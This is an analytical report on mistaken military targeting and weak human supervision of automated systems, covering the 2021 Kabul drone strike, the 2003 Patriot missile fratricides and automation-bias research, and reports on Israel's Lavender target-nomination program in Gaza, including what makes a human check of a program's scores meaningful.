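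Said found no violation of the law of war, under which an honest mistake can be lawful if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. He considered the cell's conclusion wrong but "not unreasonable". There is strong evidence that the cell's belief was honest, but weaker evidence that it did everything feasible, since the car spent more than three and a half hours at the aid group's office over two visits and the cell never established whose office it was. McKenzie insisted "this was not a rushed strike", although he also said his officers had been under extreme time pressure.

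Said may have answered this point in the classified report. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, says in CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* that what his committee had learned left him with serious concerns that the public summary did not address. The Department of Defense Inspector General issued another report a year after the strike, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), but it is also classified.

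### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

US policy uses two phrases for the certainty needed to attack, "reasonable certainty" and the stricter "near certainty". Like the law of war, it sets no numerical threshold.

McKenzie said that the standard for the Kabul strike was reasonable certainty, and explained that the strike cell had acted in self-defence under rules of engagement for imminent threats. According to Just Security, those rules reportedly required reasonable certainty that the target was correct and that the attack would not harm civilians. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to need a higher standard, because officers would have time to study a target's pattern of life.

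The higher standard comes from the Presidential Policy Guidance that President Obama approved in May 2013. It applied to counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", meaning places where American forces were openly at war, so it did not cover Afghanistan at the time. It required near certainty that the intended target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017 with rules that left more room for exceptions. President Biden's rules of October 2022 restored the near-certainty requirement on both points, again only outside active war zones.

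A standard of near certainty might not have saved Ahmadi. McKenzie said that the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians, and people who are convinced can sincerely report that they are nearly certain. A standard expressed as a degree of belief depends on the judgement of the same people whose bias it is meant to control. It helps more when it leads to extra work, such as days of observation or a second team's opinion. A commander who needed near certainty might have asked why some of the 60 reports conflicted, or what the building at the second compound was, but he might also have asked the cell whether it was sure and accepted the answer.

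### Unique circumstances or a faulty method

Said warned repeatedly against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one. The cell had about eight hours to work, with a recent massacre in mind, and it had no informants or troops in the city beyond the airport. He argued that an ordinary counterterrorism strike comes after days or more spent building a pattern of life. McKenzie made the same distinction when reporters asked whether the United States could safely carry out strikes in Afghanistan after its troops had left.

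The Just Security essay, by a former official who had defended the professionalism of drone operators, disputes this. It argues that the strike cell relied on methods the military had refined over many years, and that these failed at several points at once. The cell treated ordinary acts as proof, took a bystander for a combatant because he was near Ahmadi, failed to recognise an aid group's office after 20 years of American presence in Kabul, and mistook a gas fire for a bomb. Urgency may explain why the officers had little time to check their conclusions, but not why nobody had been assigned beforehand to challenge them.

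In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, says investigators had made recommendations like Said's many times before. He thinks the root problem is nearly always how intelligence is assessed, which the government refuses to discuss. He also notes that the military corrected its story only because outsiders could investigate. Kabul was full of journalists, and security cameras had recorded Ahmadi's day. Few people could have investigated a strike in a remote part of Pakistan or Yemen, so nobody knows how many similar mistakes have gone unnoticed.

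The Uruzgan strike supports the critics, because different people made the same kinds of error there, in open country and with American soldiers nearby. But Said has a point about time, because a few more days of watching would probably have shown Ahmadi going to the same office each morning and coming home to a house full of children.

### What became of the recommendations

Said's three recommendations applied only to urgent strikes in cities. He wanted a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a review of how cells check for civilians. To counter the bias, he suggested a "red team" of people in the room whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. In the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), he imagines such a person pointing out that what the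 cell was seeing might be sinister but "could also be very benign".

*No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that the generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command largely agreed with him. They recommended no punishments, and Austin imposed none when he approved their recommendations in December 2021. Some of what he approved is classified, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* notes that the Pentagon announced no changes to procedure that day. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether strike cells acquired red teams.

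In August 2022, the Department of Defense made a broader public commitment in its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. The plan provided for red teams to help avoid mistaken identifications and for specialist officers at military commands to work on preventing civilian harm. It also called for closer study of where civilians were before an attack. These measures extended Said's main idea beyond emergencies. CIVIC (2024) called the plan an unprecedented commitment to changing how the US military prevents and responds to civilian harm.

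The programme lasted about three years. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended it against the advice of senior officers. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

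Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their opinion is informed but cannot be tested. Some members of Congress have warned that the cuts may break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August 2026 the criticism had made a partial restoration possible. But the following month the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

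### Strikes since 2025

More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also allowed lower-level officers to authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of people and things they may attack. Neither change directly alters how certain officers must be, and the current requirement remains unclear. But it is easier to be certain that someone fits a broader category. An officer can be nearly certain that someone has a connection to a listed group while knowing very little about what that person does.

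Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration says are smuggling drugs. The administration calls the people aboard "unlawful combatants", a label many international lawyers reject because smuggling is a crime and does not by itself make anyone a fighter in a war. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, said after a classified briefing in October 2025 that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers the military did not need to positively identify the individuals on a boat before striking it. By her account, it needed only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate.

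In Kabul, the strike cell at least had to reach a conclusion about the driver, which investigators could later show was wrong. In the boat strikes, by Jacobs's account, officers don't need to know who is aboard. A mistake would not necessarily appear in official figures either. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), that count excludes everyone who died in the boat strikes.

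## The Patriot missile system in 2003 and the supervision of automatic fire

People identified the targets at Uruzgan and in Kabul by watching video, but in the Patriot, an American air-defence system, a computer makes the first identification and soldiers supervise it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three allied airmen after the computer reported incoming missiles. Although nobody meant to attack a person, these losses are some of the best evidence of what soldiers do when a machine identifies a target and they have very little time to question it, because investigators documented them unusually well.

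### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where soldiers sit at screens. Its computer classifies each object by its speed, height and path, and by its response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has called this override "man-in-the-loop", although someone who can only interrupt the machine is usually called "on the loop".

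Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

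### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed instantly. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals.

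The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. The inquiry, which had access to witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, put the time they had to decide at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army, puts it at less than ten seconds.

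Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. This crew also had almost nothing to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

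US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the crew had no warning in the cockpit. But a failed transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified. In FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, a Patriot commander said that crews may not fire on an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor even if its IFF has failed. This rule could not protect the Tornado because the computer had already classified it as a missile.

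The British board also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them so broad that a jet coming in to land could match them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

### The F/A-18

After this loss, commanders had some batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people another chance to check the target.

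Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a raid near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile, and the battalion's command post accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's account of Central Command's findings, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the others more convincing.

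The agreement between the two batteries may have been very weak evidence of a real missile. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of missiles that did not exist. Interference between their radars could therefore make two batteries appear to confirm each other.

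Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives the fullest account of what the second crew saw. He was a television reporter who had travelled with the battery, but he left before the shooting and relied on unnamed Army sources for what happened. The screen showed a highly credible missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the crew's position. The crew had only seconds, and two Patriots launched before anyone pressed the tab that would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

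According to Hawley, the launch came so soon because the batteries were in automatic mode when the officer directing the battle from the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Riggs describes the same sequence, but The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch. If Hawley and Riggs are right, the system fired without anyone having decided to attack.

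Hawley also believes the symbol never represented White's aircraft. He says there was no missile where the computer had placed one, and when the interceptor arrived and searched with its own seeker, it found the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought that unfair because the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody.

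White was flying with another F/A-18, which also changed to a missile symbol on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Riggs reports that officers there had orders to launch but had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire. The battalion's data recorders were broken, so this account is hard to confirm. If it is true, a crew with the same equipment and a similar false symbol avoided the error by taking time to check.

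### Where the faults lay

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a descending jet to an anti-radiation missile | Radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track |
| Identification equipment | The transponder failed without warning, and the battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes | Probably minor, since a false track has no transponder to query |
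| Training | The crew had learned to trust the symbol and had little practice with false alarms | The crew did not check the speed, and the officer overlooked what automatic mode would do |
| Command | The battery lacked communications, and planners had routed aircraft without regard to Patriot positions | Standby was the only barrier to automatic fire, and units had not shared warnings about false tracks |

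A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found similar faults across the Patriot force. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third fault was that the Patriots operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

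Because aircraft sorties far outnumbered missiles, even a very accurate computer would produce untrustworthy alarms. If it mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,000, it would report about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a missile symbol would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The actual situation was probably worse, because Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. A unit in Jordan had encountered false tracks before the invasion, but nobody passed this information on to the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

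### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team blamed "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without due regard for the effect on the remaining operators, and concluded that alertness was the wrong place to start. Designers had automated what they could and left operators whatever the system could not handle. Nobody had identified those remaining tasks or tested whether a person could do them.

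Hawley argues that the tasks are close to impossible. Someone who watches a reliable machine for weeks stops checking it and keeping track of the wider situation, then has to resume both within seconds when something unusual happens. The training made this worse because it consisted largely of fixed drills, which crews could pass without ever having to decide whether the computer was wrong. Hawley had described most of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

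Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army buys software. Soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign, so even known faults were not fixed. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but neither the software nor the training changed. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information. His argument is persuasive for the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down was almost cut off, but less so for the F/A-18, given what the southern battery managed to do.

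After the errors of 2003, the Army made changes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley, describes a Weapon Safe setting that requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. Instructors also began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and crews made similar errors in a 2006 test of new software. Hawley now says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's policy paper, concludes from the Patriot case that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service.

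A culture that favours human judgement does not always prevent mistaken attacks either. Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy system with very similar automatic functions. The Navy staffs Aegis with several trained sailors who identify aircraft themselves and learn that parts of the system can fail. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military one.

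### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cannot show how often people defer to a machine, since investigators seldom study cases where deferring did no harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and compared the results with what participants knew about AI.

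People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also responded to the difficulty of the task and to the description of the adviser as highly competent. Patriot crews resembled the people with a little knowledge, because they knew the system well enough to operate it but had learned little about how it failed.

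These participants were members of the public answering a survey, and none of them believed they were under missile attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by comparing people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. This is the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, and it suggests that training in decision-making can help.

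The study does not show that a Patriot crew would have done better. Those soldiers also had military training, but it had taught them to trust the machine. The researchers note that some failures come from decisions high up in an organisation rather than an individual operator's bias, and they propose experiments on teams to study this. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may be an example. They had an alarming symbol, no IFF reply and no other source of information, so believing the computer was not obviously irrational.

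### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automation reply that nobody can calculate an interception by hand while a ballistic missile is falling, and that hesitating can also get people killed. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which struck a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriots did much better in 2003. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits them with destroying all nine missiles they engaged and undoubtedly saving many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

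Hawley accepts much of this. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. US policy similarly exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its special approval process for autonomous weapons. Human control also carried a risk in 2003. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. There were no more missiles for them to stop, but Hawley believes the decision effectively removed them from the war, because permission would often have come too late.

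The need for speed justifies automatic calculation and guidance, and in a mass attack it probably justifies automatic launch. It is a weaker justification for automatic launch in 2003, when missiles came a few at a time and many friendly aircraft were in the air. Crews could have used narrower criteria and a consent step like Weapon Safe, at least against suspected anti-radiation missiles. Nobody knows how many of the nine interceptions would have failed if launches had required an operator's consent.

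### What changes when the target is a person

People defending against a missile must act before it hits, but attackers usually choose when to strike a person. The people watching the vehicles at Uruzgan and the car in Kabul had hours to check further. Officers who only briefly check computer-generated names may be short of time mainly because their own side has produced so many. Waiting is also less risky in most such cases, since a suspect who goes home can often be found again.

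Telling fighters from civilians is also harder than the identification task on which the Patriot's computer made its mistakes. Fighters have no characteristic speed and path as ballistic missiles do, and civilians don't carry transponders that answer a query.

Armed forces find out when they have shot down their own aircraft. The Tornado did not land, its recorder survived, and two governments investigated within months. But when a civilian is wrongly identified and killed, the mistake can go unnoticed, and the next crew will then trust the system a little more.

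## Lavender and the computer-generated lists of people in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that a computer program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before a bombing.

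Lavender is a decision-support system rather than a weapon, because it doesn't fire anything. Even Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that a person decides separately on each strike, so the dispute is about how much that person checks.

The army also uses a program called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which proposes buildings as targets. In practice, Lavender and the Gospel can lead to the same address. An earlier +972 investigation, quoted by Common Dreams, found that the Gospel let the army strike, on a massive scale, homes where only one Hamas member lived, even a junior one.

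### What the officers described

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be targeted this way, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

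The army was also running out of targets. The opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, it said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

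Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned what these people had in common, looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied the system with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, calls this method "positive-unlabeled learning", in which a program has confirmed examples of militants and compares everyone else with them. Because the program has no confirmed examples of civilians, its developers cannot easily tell from the data how often it flags one, so somebody has to check a sample by hand.

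According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use, and officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, they only confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he did this dozens of times a day and had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

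Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, but sometimes he was not there when the army bombed it. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior suspect. The army mostly used unguided bombs for these attacks because it did not want to spend expensive ones on people it considered unimportant.

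### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and not a list of people whom troops may attack. It denied having any artificial intelligence that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It also rejected the claim of a "policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", a denial that leaves open whether it bombed suspects at home.

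In a longer statement (2024, last updated in October 2026), the IDF says that a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must weigh the civilian harm expected from that particular attack before deciding whether to strike. The IDF also says that nobody may rely on a Lavender entry or a Habsora suggestion alone.

That statement describes what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Officers ignoring the rules would not fully explain the difference, because the sources say the army itself approved the shorter check, and on that point one account must be wrong. The IDF could help settle the matter by publishing how many names its analysts rejected or how long they spent on each, but its statement gives neither figure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the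 British defence think tank RUSI, says the reported claims cannot be fully verified unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, but finds that the evidence points to a military more interested in speed than accuracy.

### What is confirmed, denied or unknown

The IDF's denial is weakest on prediction. In 2023 the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gave a lecture about software that starts from known militants and looks for similar people. The Guardian's *Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (2024) quotes him saying that his unit could "find the rest of them". Abraham's account of the lecture also quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The lecture shows that Unit 8200 had built software to predict who was a militant, but he was talking about a campaign in 2021, so it doesn't establish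 how the army used such tools after October 2023.

SpaceWar, a military news site, points out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so even a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

A Washington Post report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives the officers' account some separate support. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The part quoted by Slashdot also describes Lavender as using a percentage score to predict whether a person belongs to a militant group. But an intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the IDF said that the tools had, if anything, made the human process more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

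More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the intended target turned out not to have been in the house. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reports that officers described gathering data from thousands of hacked phones and said the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike.

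These 24 people may include some of the earlier witnesses, because Abraham conducted both investigations, and he and Szor published some of the film's testimony in earlier articles. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties. His objection is somewhat persuasive against statements about army-wide policy, but less so against an officer's account of his own working day.

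The reaction in Israel did little to settle the facts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the military chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film an attack on the state and promised to look into legal action, and that the army had not decided whether to investigate because its officials hadn't seen the film.

Casualty figures cannot establish Lavender's error rate. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war came from 1,340 families. This fits a pattern of strikes on homes, but it doesn't show which strikes began with Lavender. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) summarises a later investigation, which used an Israeli intelligence count of 8,900 named fighters to calculate that five in six of the dead in the first 19 months were civilians.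 That calculation covers every kind of attack and counts as civilians any dead fighters whom Israeli intelligence had not named.

| Claim | Israeli military's position | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists | Confirmed, as a database | None needed |
| It scores people by likely membership | Denied | The Unit 8200 lecture and the Post's report make the denial hard to believe |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Denies that a kill list exists | Four of Abraham's six sources; no public document |
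| About 10 per cent of those marked were errors | No figure given | The officers' account of one sample |
| Officers checked junior suspects for about 20 seconds | Denied | The officers' accounts; how common this was is unknown |
| The army routinely bombed suspects at home | Denies a policy of killing tens of thousands this way | Officers in both investigations; the UN's figures on families |

### A score and a legal finding

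The two sides agree on the legal test. The IDF says it may attack members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities, which broadly matches the rules described earlier. A score for likely membership does not establish that a person meets this test, even when the program works as intended.

Lavender's scores depend heavily on whom its developers counted as militants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its examples included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A rescue worker on that payroll is normally a civilian. A program that has learned from such people will give high scores to others like them, even when it works as designed. Another source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative. The legal test is what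 such a person does now, which his old contacts may not reveal.

The cut-off score is also a policy choice. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that this sometimes made targets of police and civil defence staff. A man with a score of 70 could therefore become a target from one day to the next without having done anything, even though his legal status can't depend on how many other targets the air force has left.

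Lavender's scores are attached to records, often built around a phone, rather than directly to people, and people in Gaza constantly changed or shared phones during the war. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A bomb could therefore hit someone else's house even when the program was right about the suspect.

If a score of 80 meant an 80 per cent chance of membership, one in five people with that score would not be members. Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but the customary rule on doubt still requires attackers to assess the evidence against each person, even if most people on a list are correctly identified.

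Woodcock and Rehak go further and conclude that Lavender's use systematically violates international humanitarian law. Their conclusion follows fairly easily if the officers' account is accurate. But if analysts examined every name as the IDF describes, critics would need to show where those examinations failed.

Even when a finding of membership is correct, the commander has to judge proportionality. The officers said a fixed allowance of civilian deaths replaced this judgement for junior suspects. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually.

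### Why a good program can produce a bad list

An invented example shows how much depends on the human check. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 people are fighters, and a program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 2 per cent of the other 98,000 people. It then flags 1,800 people correctly and 1,960 wrongly. Suppose also that reviewers check the list and, for simplicity, never remove a real fighter.

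| Stage | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Reviewers remove 80% of wrong flags | 1,800 | 392 | 82% |
| Reviewers remove 10% of wrong flags | 1,800 | 1,764 | About 51% |

Both sets of reviewers are "humans in the loop" and would look the same on an organisation chart. If women made up a tenth of the people wrongly flagged, the check that B. described would resemble the weaker set of reviewers, because it would remove those women but leave every civilian man on the list.

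These figures are not an estimate for Lavender. Wrongly flagging 2 per cent of Gaza's population would have meant about 45,000 errors, more than the total number of people it reportedly marked. The officers' figure of 90 per cent is the share of flagged people whom staff judged to be correctly flagged, whereas the 90 per cent in the example is the share of fighters whom the program finds. To match the officers' figure, the invented program could wrongly flag only 200 civilians, or one in 490.

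Lavender may have achieved this when staff took their sample, but there are reasons to doubt that the figure held up. In a sample of several hundred names, chance would shift the result by only a few percentage points, whereas a change of threshold could shift it much more. If someone lowered the invented program's threshold so that it found 95 per cent of fighters but flagged 4 per cent of everyone else, the list would gain 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians. Only a third of the people on it would then be fighters. If B. is correct that the army kept moving the threshold, one sample from the second week cannot show that every later list was as accurate.

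It is also unclear what the sample measured. Abraham describes it at one point as testing "affiliation with Hamas" and at another as showing that 10 per cent of targets did not belong to the military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many people were affiliated with it without being fighters. If the staff accepted any affiliation as correct, the share of lawful targets was lower than 90 per cent.

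### What makes a human check independent

A person reviewing a program's score needs evidence that the program did not use. Suppose the program flags a man because he often phones a known militant. An analyst who sees the same calls in the file will probably find them suspicious too, though the militant may be the man's cousin. Rereading the file can catch a slip, such as a wrong name, but it won't correct a mistake about what the calls mean. An informant who knows the family or a captured membership list could reveal that mistake.

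The IDF uses "independent" more loosely than this. It states that an analyst independently examines a Habsora suggestion in light of the sources behind it, together with additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently meet that requirement by rereading what the program had already used. It would help if analysts recorded their own judgement before seeing the score, as participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiments on automation bias did before receiving advice.

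Time matters too, though the shortage in Gaza was partly a choice. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes a little over 200 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 analysts about 37 days, working ten hours a day. That is a lot of work for a military at war, but targeting these suspects was less urgent than intercepting an incoming missile. Longer checks could have helped avoid bombing the wrong family, but one officer defended the short check by saying that it was not worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant.

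Reviewers must also be able to refuse. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order, while superiors shouted at them for more targets. Another source, in the investigation of Habsora, said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Adding names was easy. One officer said he put about 1,200 people into the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A useful check would let a single analyst who had doubts stop an attack, and would require several people to agree before it went ahead.

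Reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. After a bomb destroys a house, someone has to find out who died and whether the intended man was among them, then tell the analyst and the people who set the threshold. An army can test its reviewers before any attack by adding the files of known civilians to their queue and counting how many they approve as targets. The same test would work for any target-nomination software, including the American programs.

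### Was it no worse than human analysts?

Some of the officers thought the program was better than the people working with it. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point, since a program isn't driven by fear or revenge. The crew at Uruzgan and the strike cell in Kabul were trained people watching live video, and fear and suspicion led both to kill civilians.

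But nobody has published the comparison that would test this claim. Researchers would need to give Lavender and a group of analysts the same people to assess, using the same definition of a fighter, and then establish the truth from other evidence. The army instead had staff check a sample of the program's answers by hand, which made their judgement the standard of accuracy. Such a test can show how often Lavender agreed with analysts, but not that it was more accurate than they were.

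The comparison also leaves out scale. Lavender produced 37,000 names in a few weeks. Without it, analysts would have produced a much shorter list, probably made up mostly of senior commanders. At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 50 names would contain five mistakes and a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700. A program's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it misreads second-hand phones, it will make the same error throughout Gaza, while an analyst who misreads one phone has made only one error.

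The army could have used both Lavender and human analysts, with the program suggesting where to look and the analysts then investigating properly. The IDF says it did this. The officers' evidence is damaging because they describe the army using the program instead of investigating.

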